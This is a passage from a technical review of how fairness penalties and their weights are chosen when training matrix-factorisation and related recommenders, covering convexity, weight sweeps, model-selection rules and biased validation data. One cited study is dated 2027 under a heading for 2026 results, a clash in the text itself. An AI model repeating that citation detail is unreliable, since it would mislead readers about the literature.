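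Yao and Huang also found that penalising one kind of unfairness could increase another. In their simulation, the absolute penalty raised underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.135, and the non-parity penalty raised value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.697. On MovieLens, the underestimation penalty raised non-parity from 0.036 to 0.058. They concluded that no single objective was best for every measure and that practitioners must decide which kind of unfairness matters most in their application.

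### Single weights

Neither study reports how accuracy and fairness change as the weight varies. Yao and Huang always weighted the two equally, and Cho and colleagues report the DEE penalty at one λ for the simulated data and one for the real data. So we can't tell whether a smaller weight would have removed most of the gap with much less loss of accuracy.

In the earlier two-group example, the accuracy loss grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so closing half the gap loses only a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it. Cho and colleagues report models with almost no DEE left. If real data behave similarly, those models are in the range where each further reduction loses the most accuracy.

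Using a single weight also makes it hard to compare penalties. The same λ can be strong for one penalty and weak for another, so the DEE penalty's higher RMSE on MovieLens may mean only that it had a stronger effect. A fair comparison would measure each penalised model's accuracy at the same level of DEE, which requires several weights for each penalty.

RMSE also does not show how good the recommended lists are. Cho and colleagues retrained on MovieLens with a threshold of 4 stars and looked at each user's 10 to 200 highest-rated films. They found that the DEE penalty made the lists more equal across groups, but did not report any measure of how well the lists matched what users liked.

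### Tests on related models

Reruns of the early penalties on other models suggest a larger loss of accuracy when researchers measure the ranking. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used Yao and Huang's penalties as a baseline on LightGCN, a close relative of matrix factorisation. LightGCN also predicts with the product of a user vector and an item vector, but first blends each vector with those of the connected items or users.

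They averaged ten runs and compared the top ten recommendations. They measured fairness by how far the items recommended to women differ from those recommended to men, with 0 for identical distributions:

| Data | Model | NDCG | Difference between women's and men's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | No penalty | 0.2018 | 0.2919 |
| MovieLens 1M | Yao and Huang's penalties | 0.1961 | 0.2097 |
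| MovieLens 1M | Adversarial training | 0.1963 | 0.1532 |
| Last FM | No penalty | 0.1971 | 0.2860 |
| Last FM | Yao and Huang's penalties | 0.1863 | 0.2201 |
| Last FM | Adversarial training | 0.1887 | 0.1382 |

The penalties lowered NDCG by 2.8 per cent on MovieLens and 5.5 per cent on Last FM. They also reduced the difference between women's and men's recommendations by about a quarter, whereas Cho and colleagues' value penalty had increased DEE. Adversarial training made recommendations much more equal at about the same accuracy. But this comparison also uses only one result per method, and Yao and Huang's penalties target errors in ratings, not the measure in this table.

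Some papers report no loss of accuracy, or even a gain. Xu and colleagues' own method removes interactions that seem to carry gender information, then trains the model to stay close to the original data. It reached an NDCG of 0.2138 on MovieLens, above the plain model, and cut the difference to 0.1183. Its objective has several added terms, so we can't credit the gain to fairness alone.

In *RecSys-Fairness*, dos Santos and Comarela (2026) tested matrix factorisation itself. They left the training unchanged and adjusted the predictions afterwards. Their program makes several randomly altered copies of the predicted rating matrix. A solver then picks one copy of each user's row to make the user groups' average squared errors as equal as possible. They report cutting the variance between the groups' errors by up to 65.57 per cent without a significant loss in RMSE.

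This is little evidence of how much accuracy a training penalty loses. The experiment also used only the 300 most active users and the 1,000 most-rated films in MovieLens 1M, which gives a matrix about half full, compared with 4 per cent for the whole dataset. Because the solver looks only for equal errors, it can succeed by making predictions worse for the better-served group.

Results for Togashi and Abe's exposure penalty, described earlier, give a better idea of how much accuracy is lost in matrix factorisation on click-type data. With a large coefficient, NDCG fell by 11 per cent on MovieLens 20M and by 5 per cent on the Million Song Dataset.

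### Curves from 2026

More recent papers vary the weight, but on other kinds of model and often with other ideas of fairness. Zhang, Fang and Sun (2027) report the most detailed grid of weights in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*. They used DeepFM, a neural network that combines a factorisation method with a deeper network. They argue that users who contribute more to training should get recommendations at least as good as other users', and that users who contribute similar amounts should be treated alike. Each requirement has its own penalty.

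One experiment tested ten coefficients, from 0 to 5, for each of two penalties, and trained all 100 combinations on MovieLens 100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings. NDCG was highest, at 0.3444, with a coefficient of 0.01 for equality within groups and 0 for the ordering of groups. It fell by about 5 to 10 per cent at high settings. Raising either coefficient improved the kind of fairness that its penalty targets.

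The drop in accuracy isn't large compared with chance variation. In the main results, the plain DeepFM model had an NDCG of 0.3355 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0233, or 7 per cent of the score. Two runs could easily differ by as much as the fairness penalties lower the score. The study also used an optimiser that adjusts the directions of conflicting gradients, so its coefficients don't set the balance between accuracy and fairness in the same way as the weight in a simple sum.

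The loss of accuracy can depend heavily on the base model. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier adversarial method that removes sensitive information from user vectors, tuning it separately for each model. On MovieLens 100K it lowered NDCG by 4 per cent with DeepFM but by 58 per cent with neural collaborative filtering, which uses a neural network to combine user and item vectors. The loss measured on one model may therefore be a poor guide to the loss on another, including matrix factorisation.

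*When Popularity Fails* varied the strength of adversarial training in a two-tower network, which uses one neural network to produce user vectors and another to produce item vectors. Its best result was at 0.001, the smallest weight in the sensitivity test. A separate experiment without the adversary supplies a value for a weight of 0. Higher is better in every column:

| Adversarial weight | Share of users with a relevant item in the top ten | Fair exposure | Equal treatment of groups |
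|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0792 | 0.595 | 0.415 |
| 0.001 | 0.0801 | 0.612 | 0.689 |
| 0.01 | 0.0755 | 0.573 | 0.621 |
| 0.1 | 0.0698 | 0.523 | 0.530 |

Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.001 made the treatment of groups much more equal. Accuracy also rose, but only by about five users out of 6,040, which may be chance. Beyond 0.001, all three scores fell. The best weight could be anywhere between 0 and 0.01, since 0.001 is the only value tested in that range. The paper describes a 2.1 per cent loss of accuracy at 0.001, but no comparison in its tables gives that figure.

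Accuracy and fairness can also rise together for longer. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender built from large language models. The recommender writes a short pitch for each item, addressed to the user, and then scores the items. A separate program reorders the list based on the user's likely interest, each item's past exposure and its chance of getting a click.

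Gong and colleagues varied the influence of the click term from 0 to 100 on Amazon data for CDs and vinyl. Accuracy, fairness and the items' expected clicks all improved between 0 and about 10, and all three levelled off beyond 20. They say this challenges the assumption that the interests of users, items and platforms must conflict.

The setting varied here, however, is an exponent on the predicted chance of a click, not a fairness weight. That prediction depends on how similar the item's description is to the user's interests. Raising the exponent gives the program more information about what the user might like, so better accuracy is unsurprising. The evidence that fairness improves is also inconsistent. An exponent of 0 should have the same effect as removing the click term, and a separate test without that term gave an unfairness score of 0.1535, slightly better than the full system's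 0.1589.

Another setting in the same system does control the balance between the user's interest and fair exposure. When Gong and colleagues raised the maximum weight on the user's interest from 0.1 to 1, NDCG rose from 0.434 to 0.499 and the unfairness score rose from 0.105 to 0.159, which is the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Their unfairness score compares the exposure of popular and unpopular items with their shares in the training data. A system can therefore score well by preserving past differences in popularity, as they acknowledge.

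## Can every trade-off be reached by some weight?

Some trade-offs between accuracy and fairness cannot be reached with any weight, however fine the search. Minimising a weighted sum finds only models on the lower convex boundary of the attainable pairs of accuracy loss and penalty. This is the line a string would follow if pulled tight underneath all the points on the plot. Where the trade-off curve rises above this boundary, no λ produces the models on that part of the curve.

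### A model that no weight selects

Suppose a company has three recommenders to choose from, with these invented scores:

| Model | Accuracy loss | Penalty | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.654 | 0.608 | 0.562 |
| Middle | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.560 |
| Fair | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.686 | 0.612 | 0.538 |

None of the three models beats another on both accuracy and fairness, but the middle model never has the lowest total. It beats the accurate model only if c is above 0.04/0.10 = 0.4, and the fair model only if c is below 0.02/0.12 = 0.17. No c satisfies both conditions. The model with the lowest total changes from the accurate one to the fair one at c = 0.06/0.22 = 0.27, or a λ of about 0.21. A company that can tolerate an accuracy loss of 0.75 would want the middle model, but tuning λ would never produce it.

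The middle model has a penalty of 0.14 and an accuracy loss of 0.74. On a straight line from the accurate model to the fair one, the accuracy loss at that penalty is 0.727, so the middle model has a higher total than that point at any weight. The point's total is an average of the totals at the two ends, so it can't be lower than both. At least one of the other two models therefore always has a lower total than the middle one.

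*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with two measures of fairness and three decision rules, none of which beats another on both measures. A weighted sum finds two of the rules and misses the one with the highest expected reward.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that random mixing can fill such a gap. If the company used the accurate model for a random 55 per cent of requests and the fair model for the rest, the average accuracy loss would be 0.727 and the average penalty 0.14. But the weight doesn't determine that share, because every mixture of the two models ties at the same λ. Two people with identical histories might also get recommendations from different models.

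### A curve with only two reachable points

Ramirez and colleagues describe a case where the model is a single number x between 0 and π/2. The objective, cos x, can stand for the accuracy loss, and the quantity to limit, sin x, can stand for the penalty. As x rises, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and the penalty rises from 0 to 1, so the trade-off curve is a quarter circle that bulges upwards. If the penalty must not exceed 0.5, the best model has x = 0.52 and a loss of 0.87.

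The weighted sum is cos x + c sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative between x = 0 and x = π/2, so the function is shaped like a hill and its lowest point must be at one end. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, so minimising it gives the most accurate and least fair model when c is below 1, and the fairest and least accurate when c is above 1. The two ends tie at c = 1, so no value of c gives a model between them, such as the one at x = 0.52.

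A weighted sum does work if the objective and the limited quantity are both convex, because the limit's Lagrange multiplier is then the right coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues prove this by showing that, with that coefficient, the weighted sum has a slope of zero at the constrained solution, and a convex function is at its lowest wherever its slope is zero. In the cosine example, which is not convex, the multiplier is 0.58 and the slope at x = 0.52 is also zero, but that point is a maximum. The total there is 1.15, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at x = π/2, so this coefficient makes the desired model the worst one.

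### Which penalties are convex

A measure is convex in the predicted ratings if its value for the average of two sets of predictions is never above the average of its values for the two sets. Yao and Huang's non-parity and value unfairness are convex because a group's average prediction is a linear function of the predictions, and the absolute value of a linear function is convex. The squared error and Togashi and Abe's exposure penalty are also convex.

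The other three measures put an absolute value or a maximum inside another absolute value, which breaks the rule. The table gives women's and men's average errors on one item for two invented models. Each measure is 0 for both models but 1 for their average:

| Measure | Errors in one model | Errors in the other | Errors in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute unfairness | +1, +1 | −1, +1 | 0, +1 |
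| Underestimation unfairness | −2, −2 | +2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Overestimation unfairness | +2, +2 | −2, 0 | 0, +1 |

DEE isn't convex either. A counterexample has one woman, one man, one literature course and one science course, with a threshold of 3 stars. One model predicts 4 for all four cells, and another predicts 2.5 for three cells and 1 for the fourth. DEE is 0 for both models but 1.5 for their average, which predicts 3.25 for three cells and 2.5 for the fourth. The same example shows that CVS, UGF and DER aren't convex.

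Yao and Huang's smoothing is also slightly non-convex, because its slope drops from 2 to 1 as a gap passes 1. Few gaps in their film data are likely to be that large. The standard Huber loss is convex.

With a convex penalty, every trade-off could be reached by some weight if the model limited the nuclear norm, the usual convex substitute for limiting the rank. The average of two allowed matrices would then also be allowed, and its accuracy loss and penalty would be no higher than the averages for the two, so the trade-off curve couldn't bulge above a straight line between two of its points. This follows from the definitions, but it applies to a different family of models from the factorisations that Yao and Huang trained.

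A non-convex penalty can still have a convex trade-off curve. If each prediction could move independently, DEE could be reduced with the least loss of accuracy by moving the predictions nearest the threshold across it first, then those further away. Each further reduction would lose at least as much accuracy as the last, so the curve would be convex. The non-convexity of DEE therefore does not by itself prove that some trade-offs can't be reached by any weight.

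Even then, the weight may be useless for choosing among them. In Cho and colleagues' simulation with the widest preference gap, every true rating is +1 or −1, so a perfect model's predictions are all equally far from the threshold. Moving 1 per cent of them to the threshold, in the right groups, raises the average squared error by 0.01 and lowers DEE by 0.04. The trade-off curve is a straight line, and every model on it scores the same at c = 0.25, or λ = 0.2. With unsmoothed DEE and no limit on rank, a smaller λ would leave the predictions unchanged and a larger one would remove the whole gap.

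### What short vectors do

Multiplying user vectors by item vectors makes the training objective non-convex even without a penalty. With one user, one item and a rating of 1, the loss (pq − 1)² is 0 when p and q are both 1 or both −1, but 1 at the average of those two points, where both are 0. This non-convexity makes training harder, but it doesn't remove any trade-offs by itself. The available trade-offs depend on which matrices of predictions the vectors can produce. Vectors can produce any matrix only if they have at least as many entries as the shorter side of the rating matrix. With fewer entries, they may be unable to produce the average of two matrices they can each produce, because the average of two low-rank matrices usually has a higher rank than either.

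Even with a convex penalty, there can be trade-offs that no weight reaches. Suppose a woman rates two items 1 and 0.5, and a man rates them 1 and −0.5. The model gives each person and each item a single number and has no offsets, so one person's predictions must be a multiple of the other's.

| Model | Woman's predictions | Man's predictions | Summed squared error | Value unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
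| Most accurate | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In between | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.12, 0.16 | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Perfectly fair | 0, 0.5 | 0, −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of most accurate and perfectly fair | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, −0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

At c = 3, the most accurate model and the perfectly fair one both have a total of 2, and every other model with one-number vectors has a higher total. A smaller c gives the most accurate model and a larger c gives the perfectly fair one, so no weight gives anything in between. Averaging the two models' predictions gives a model that is both much more accurate and much fairer than the in-between model, but it needs two-number vectors. In general, averaging the predictions of two factorisations gives a factorisation with vectors twice as long, so with a convex penalty, a company could fill a gap by using longer vectors. In this tiny example, two-number vectors could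 match all four ratings exactly, so the conflict between accuracy and fairness comes entirely from the limit on rank.

Hu and colleagues proved a related result for linear models that predict several quantities from shared features. Such a model is a matrix factorisation of a complete rating matrix if each quantity is one item's ratings and the features are user vectors. When each user and item vector is a single number, and under some technical assumptions, weighting the items' losses reaches every trade-off only if no two items are negatively correlated, possibly after flipping the signs of some items' ratings. Two items can always meet this condition, but three cannot if one or all three pairs are negatively correlated.

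They tested this on a robot-arm dataset by training 100,000 models to predict three torques from one shared feature, each with random weights on the three losses. The models clustered where one or two of the predictions were good and missed a large central region where all three were moderately good. Two methods that adjust the balance during training found solutions there. The theorem covers only shared vectors whose length is one, or one less than the number of quantities predicted. It also concerns prediction losses, not fairness penalties, so it doesn't settle what happens with one accuracy loss and one fairness penalty.

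### Have researchers found gaps in real recommenders?

Researchers have pointed out this limitation in recommenders but don't seem to have measured it there. *A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* (2021) notes that one film recommender balances social welfare and group fairness with a weighted sum, which finds the true trade-off curve only for convex functions.

Published curves have too few points to settle the question. *A Data-Centric Multi-Objective Learning Framework for Responsible Recommendation Systems* (2023) draws each method's curve from five models, so an empty stretch could be a real gap or just wide spacing between models. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) notes that an earlier study compared its curve with those of other methods but did not compute how far its models were from the best possible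 ones.

*Toward Pareto Efficient Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Recommendation through Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that a single network that takes the weights as an input can approximate every solution on the curve after one training run. This saves a great deal of training, but if the network minimises a weighted sum, it can cover the whole curve only if the curve is convex.

Some evidence from other models suggests that the gaps may be small. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) trained networks that edit other networks to reduce bias on census data. A weighted sum gave a trade-off curve similar to one from a search method that doesn't assume convexity, but needed more trials to cover it. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat more elaborate methods in several experiments on neural networks, and they say that existing theory doesn't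 explain this.

### Starting points and unfinished training

Everything so far assumes that training finds the global minimum. In the cosine example with c = 0.8, the global minimum is at x = π/2, but gradient descent reaches it only from starting points above 0.67. From x = 0.5, with a step size of 0.01, it moves the other way, passing x = 0.25 after about 70 steps and ending at 0 after about 110. Stopping at 70 steps would give one of the intermediate models that no weight selects, but the result would depend on the starting point and the number of steps as much as on the weight.

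Cho and colleagues' results suggest that such effects can be large. With the UGF penalty and the widest preference gap, RMSE over five runs averaged 0.564 with a standard deviation of 0.203, and DEE averaged 0.450 with a standard deviation of 0.166. In the two simulations with narrower gaps, RMSE varied by only about 0.01. Perhaps some runs settled in different minima, or had got further than others when training stopped.

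A method that can reach every trade-off in theory may still produce few useful models. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, trained classifiers to minimise the larger of two weighted terms, which avoids the convexity problem. They used 15 weights and 100 random splits of the data, which gave 1,500 networks per dataset. With the better of their two penalties, only 44 networks were Pareto-optimal on census data with gender as the sensitive feature, meaning that no other network was better on accuracy or fairness without being worse on the other. On criminal reoffending data, 89 were. Many different weights gave almost identical networks. Wei and Niethammer attributed the networks that were not Pareto-optimal mainly to imperfect optimisation, though random differences between the test sets must also have contributed.

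A single run at each weight therefore can't show whether a gap exists, because a sudden jump between neighbouring weights may come from a poor starting point, and a smooth curve may include runs that stopped too soon.

### Two or more penalties

With two penalties, the objective is

accuracy loss + c₁ × first penalty + c₂ × second penalty

and the models form a surface instead of a curve. Minimising the total now means lowering a flat plane until it touches that surface, so hollows in the surface are out of reach for the same reason as before.

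Ramirez and colleagues point out that the coefficients must be chosen jointly. Each penalty affects the other's measure, so adjusting the coefficients one at a time can fail. On MovieLens 1M, Cho and colleagues' value unfairness penalty raised DEE by half, so adding it to a model already tuned for DEE would probably require retuning the DEE weight.

The time needed to try every combination grows quickly with the number of penalties. Ten values for each of two penalties make 100 combinations. At the 87 seconds Cho and colleagues took for a DEE run on MovieLens 1M, testing all 100 with five random starts each would take 12 hours. A third penalty with ten values would raise this to five days, even if the extra penalties added nothing to the time per run.

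## How is the weight chosen in practice, and can validation data be trusted?

Most researchers who add a fairness penalty choose its weight by judgement, and some report the value without explaining the choice. Others train at several weights and compare the results on validation data, which are ratings held back for choosing settings. That comparison can mislead because the held-back ratings usually have the same gaps as the training ratings, and because small groups supply few of them.

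### What published papers do

Yao and Huang wrote that adding a weight to the penalty would be straightforward, but they weighted the prediction error and the penalty equally. A reviewer objected that their paper had no theoretical or experimental study of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Dickens, Singh and Getoor (2020) kept the weight at 1 in *HYPERFAIR* when they reran two of the penalties on MovieLens. The value penalty lowered value unfairness only from 0.349 to 0.343, a drop about the size of the variation between their five splits of the data.

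They then tried coefficients from 0 to 10,000 in a different setup, which corrects the finished predictions of a matrix factorisation. Non-parity fell almost to 0 once the coefficient passed 10, and RMSE rose only moderately. Anyone who had tested only a coefficient of 1 might have concluded that the penalty did nothing.

Cho and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.99 on simulated data and 0.9 on real data, and they don't explain either choice. They used 0.9 for both MovieLens, which has five-star ratings, and Last FM, which has ratings of +1 and −1, although squared errors on the two scales are not comparable. They chose a vector length of 512 through a search, but they describe only a training set and a test set. If they compared settings on the test ratings, their published scores are slightly too good.

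A sweep doesn't remove the judgement. *FACTER* (2025), which describes a recommender built on a large language model, reports the number of fairness violations and the ranking accuracy at five penalty weights:

| Weight | Violations, MovieLens | NDCG, MovieLens | Violations, Amazon | NDCG, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.446 | 41 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.445 | 25 | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.431 | 21 | 0.341 |
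| 0.7 | 2 | 0.419 | 17 | 0.335 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.395 | 12 | 0.312 |

The paper chooses a weight of 0.7 on the grounds that violations level off after that. They do on MovieLens, but on Amazon they fall by almost a third between 0.7 and 0.9. Someone who cared more about accuracy could defend 0.3 on MovieLens, which removes 13 of the 18 violations with almost no loss of accuracy. *Reproducing FACTER* (2026) then reused 0.7 without a new search.

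Xu and colleagues tuned three loss weights on MovieLens 1M and judged 1, 0.1 and 30 to give the best trade-off. *Disentangling Popularity and Quality* (2025) uses fairness weights between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the dataset, and stops training when NDCG has not improved for 20 rounds. This stopping rule selects the model from each run on accuracy alone, so it excludes any fairer model from later in the run.

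### Rules for picking one model

After a sweep over weights, someone has to pick one of the resulting models. Paparella, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation*, knew of no well-recognised strategy for doing so, and noted that many papers don't discuss how the model was chosen.

One possible rule is to limit the loss of accuracy. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025), which concerns classifiers, tries nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and chooses the fairest model that keeps at least 95 per cent of the plain model's validation accuracy. If no model qualifies, it chooses the most accurate one. With a similar limit of 5 per cent on the rise in RMSE, Cho and colleagues' DEE penalty would stay within the limit on both real datasets and in all three simulations of missing ratings, but exceed it in all three simulations with a preference gap.

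Other rules plot each model's accuracy loss against its fairness penalty. One selects the model nearest the ideal point, or utopia point, which combines the lowest accuracy loss and the lowest penalty that any model achieves. The hypervolume rule draws a rectangle from a bad reference point to each model and selects the model with the largest rectangle. The rectangle's area is the product of the model's improvements over the reference point in accuracy loss and penalty.

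These rules disagree even in tiny examples. The three invented recommenders from earlier had accuracy losses of 0.70 (accurate), 0.74 (middle) and 0.76 (fair), and penalties of 0.24, 0.14 and 0.02:

| Rule | Model chosen |
|---|---|
| Lowest weighted sum, λ = 0.1 | Accurate |
| Lowest weighted sum, λ = 0.3 | Fair |
| Fairest with accuracy loss at most 5 per cent above the best | Accurate |
| Fairest with accuracy loss at most 7 per cent above the best | Middle |
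| Fairest with accuracy loss at most 10 per cent above the best | Fair |
| Nearest to the ideal point (0.70, 0.02) | Fair |
| Nearest to the ideal point, both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Middle |
| Largest hypervolume, reference point (0.76, 0.24) | Middle |
| Largest hypervolume, reference point (0.80, 0.30) | Fair |

Every rule for setting the weight requires somebody to choose a number or a scale, and a small change in that choice can change the resulting weight. An accuracy budget at least puts the choice in terms that a manager or regulator can discuss.

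Paparella and colleagues propose measuring each user's distance from the ideal and adding up the squares. If one model misses the ideal by 0.5 for each of two users and another misses by 0 and 1, the average miss is the same, but the sums of squares are 0.5 and 1. The rule favours models that spread their misses evenly. It needs a score for each user on every objective, which DEE does not provide because it describes groups.

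Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, replace the ideal point with one that some set of recommendations can reach. They study ranked lists and measure fairness by how evenly items get exposure. They start with lists that contain as many relevant items as possible, then repeatedly replace the most-recommended item in some user's list with one that few or no users see, recording relevance and fairness after each change. These scores form a trade-off curve. The reference point lies a chosen fraction of the way along the curve, and the best model is the one closest to that point.

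In their illustration of three models, the plain average of relevance and fairness is highest for model A, at 0.55 against 0.5 for model C. But model C is closer to the middle of the curve, at a distance of 0.376 against 0.582, because model A does well on fairness and poorly on relevance. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* tests the method on artificial recommendation lists, where the plain average and the distance gave different winners in 73.61 per cent of cases. The choice of rule therefore matters, but this doesn't prove that the average is wrong, since the distance method is itself the standard of comparison.

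The fraction along the curve is another number between 0 and 1, where 0 favours relevance and 1 favours fairness. The 2025 paper sets it to 0.5 throughout. The 2026 study varied it in steps of 0.01 and found that it made little difference on three of the six datasets, where the curve was short or the models were almost equally relevant. On the other three, it affected which models ranked highest. The method builds its curve from the test data, so anyone who uses it to choose a weight should build the curve from validation data instead, or the test score will no longer be an independent check.

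### Where to start a sweep

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, give an unusually full procedure for choosing the coefficient. Their work lies outside recommender systems. It aims to remove differences between intersecting groups, such as African-American women and Hispanic men, when a neural network predicts criminal reoffending or insurance claims. The steps are:

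1. Set aside 20 per cent of the data as a test set.
2. Choose the network's other settings on the remaining 80 per cent, with no penalty.
3. Split that 80 per cent into a larger part for training and a smaller part for validation. Train at each coefficient with the other settings unchanged, and record accuracy and fairness on the validation part.
4. Choose a coefficient.
5. Tune the other settings again with the penalty in place, retrain on the full 80 per cent, and score the result once on the test set.

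For the range of coefficients in step 3, they suggest values of about the same size as

average validation loss of the plain model / penalty of the plain model

At that coefficient, the two terms start out equal. They offer no formula for the choice in step 4. They call it "fully exogenous", meaning it has to come from outside the method, such as from ethical standards or regulation. They describe their own choice on the reoffending data as purely arbitrary.

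Their results also show why a grid needs small values. With one of their penalties on the reoffending data, a coefficient of 10 reduced the difference between the groups' predictions from 0.194 to 0.050, and a coefficient of 80 reduced it to 0.021. The coefficient of 10 gave 83 per cent of the improvement seen at 80, with only 20 per cent of the loss of accuracy.

Cho and colleagues' figures allow a test of the ratio on matrix factorisation. Plain training on MovieLens 1M gave an RMSE of 0.8541, so the average squared error was 0.729, and the DEE was 0.2447. The ratio is about 3, or a λ of about 0.75. Similar calculations for other datasets are below. The last column converts the λ that Cho and colleagues used into a coefficient on unsmoothed DEE, assuming as before that their program averaged the squared errors:

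| Data | Squared error, plain | DEE, plain | Ratio (c) | λ | Coefficient used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.729 | 0.245 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Last FM | 0.452 | 0.084 | 5.4 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Missing ratings, severe | 0.790 | 0.120 | 6.6 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Preference gap, 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.586 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1 |

On MovieLens, a coefficient of 0.09 was enough to remove 99 per cent of DEE, so the ratio is more than 30 times too large. In the last row it is far too small: with unsmoothed DEE and no limit on rank, a coefficient below 0.25 would leave the model unchanged, and the ratio is a twentieth of that. The ratio fails there because the plain model is almost perfect, so its loss is tiny, and the size of that loss doesn't indicate how much it will rise when the penalty starts to change predictions.

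The ratio also depends on which version of the penalty is used to calculate it. Cho and colleagues' program minimises a smoothed DEE that is about a hundred times smaller than the published DEE. Using the smoothed version, the MovieLens ratio is about 325, which corresponds to a λ of 0.997.

The ratio is therefore only a rough centre for a wide sweep. A useful value could be 30 times smaller or larger, so it is better to multiply c by a constant factor at each step than to raise λ in equal steps. The nine coefficients 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 correspond to λ values from 0.03 to 0.997.

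### The price of a sweep

Testing ten weights with five random starts each requires 50 runs. A DEE run on MovieLens 1M took Cho and colleagues 87 seconds, so 50 runs would take about 72 minutes. Five runs without a fairness penalty would take 34 seconds in total.

This assumes that the vector length and the L2 weight stay fixed. Trying five values of each at every fairness weight would take 1,250 runs, or about 30 hours. Lee and colleagues retune only once, after choosing the fairness weight. With the same numbers, this takes 50 runs for the sweep and 125 for the retuning, or about four hours in total.

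They acknowledge that settings chosen without a penalty may not be the best ones with it. This is a particular concern in matrix factorisation because raising λ in the normalised objective also strengthens the L2 term, and short vectors can create a conflict between accuracy and fairness that longer ones would avoid. A sweep over λ at a fixed vector length can therefore exaggerate how much accuracy must be given up for fairness. Retuning at the end may recover some of the accuracy, but it also changes the model's fairness, so the final model needs another check on validation data before anyone looks at the test set.

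### Different L2 weights for different users

The L2 weight can itself create differences between groups, so adjusting it is another way to reduce them. In *λOpt*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2019) describe a case in which different L2 weights changed a matrix factorisation's performance by more than 30 per cent. They argue that users with different levels of activity need different weights. Finding these by grid search is infeasible, because even giving each of 128 vector entries its own weight, with ten candidates each, would take 10^128 training runs.

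Their method learns the L2 weights during a single training run, to improve ranking rather than fairness. After each training step, it computes where the vectors would move next under the current L2 weights and measures the validation loss there. It then changes the L2 weights in the direction that would lower that loss.

A small calculation shows how this could help a minority. Suppose a user's taste is a single number t, the user has rated n items whose own number is 1, and each rating contains random noise with a variance of 1. With a summed loss, the expected squared error in the estimate of t is

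(μ²t² + n)/(n + μ)²

This is smallest when μ = 1/t², so users whose tastes lie further from the average need a weaker L2 term. Let majority users have t = 0.5 and minority users t = 2, with four ratings each:

| L2 weight | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for everyone | 0.13 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 for everyone | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 4 for the majority, 0.25 for the minority | 0.13 | 0.24 |

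If most users belong to one group, tuning a single weight to minimise average error gives a value close to 4, which makes the minority's error eight times the majority's. Separate weights reduce that ratio to less than two without increasing the majority's error.

*Personalized Regularization Learning for Fairer Matrix Factorization* (Yao and Huang, 2021) uses personal L2 weights to make matrix factorisation fairer. Yao's dissertation, *Evaluating, Understanding, and Mitigating Unfairness in Recommender Systems*, identifies four kinds of bias in training data that raise the error for some groups, and treats finding the weights as a second learning task. This approach aims for equal accuracy and would not remove a preference gap, so it can't replace a DEE penalty if the goal is equal shares of recommendations.

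### Held-out ratings have the same gaps

All these procedures rely on validation ratings. Researchers usually get them by holding out a random part of the ratings, so if women rarely rate science courses, their ratings of those courses are rare in the validation set too. When a penalty improves predictions of these ratings, the improvement barely affects the validation score.

In Cho and colleagues' severe simulation, the data contain 20 ratings of a student's own group's courses for every one of the other group's. Suppose a penalty slightly worsens the squared error on a student's own group's courses and greatly improves it on the other group's:

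| | Own group's courses | Other group's courses | Average over held-out ratings | Average over all courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.714 | 0.85 |
| Penalty | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.719 | 0.71 |

With these invented errors, validation would favour the model without the penalty, although the penalty reduces the real error by a sixth. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a penalty worsened predictions for courses that students rarely rate, the validation score would reflect little of the damage.

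Yao and Huang avoided the problem in their simulation because they knew the true expected ratings, but on MovieLens they had to score held-out ratings. A reviewer pointed to existing research on ratings that are not missing at random. In the published paper, Yao and Huang acknowledge such research, but they test only basic matrix factorisation and leave modelling which ratings go missing to future work.

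### Weighting ratings by how rare they are

The standard correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of rating that seldom appear. A propensity is the probability that a particular rating is in the data. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues brought the method to recommenders in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), borrowing it from studies of cause and effect, where researchers often have to compare patients who did not receive treatments at random. With m users and n items, the corrected error is

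(1/mn) Σ (rᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)² / Pᵢⱼ

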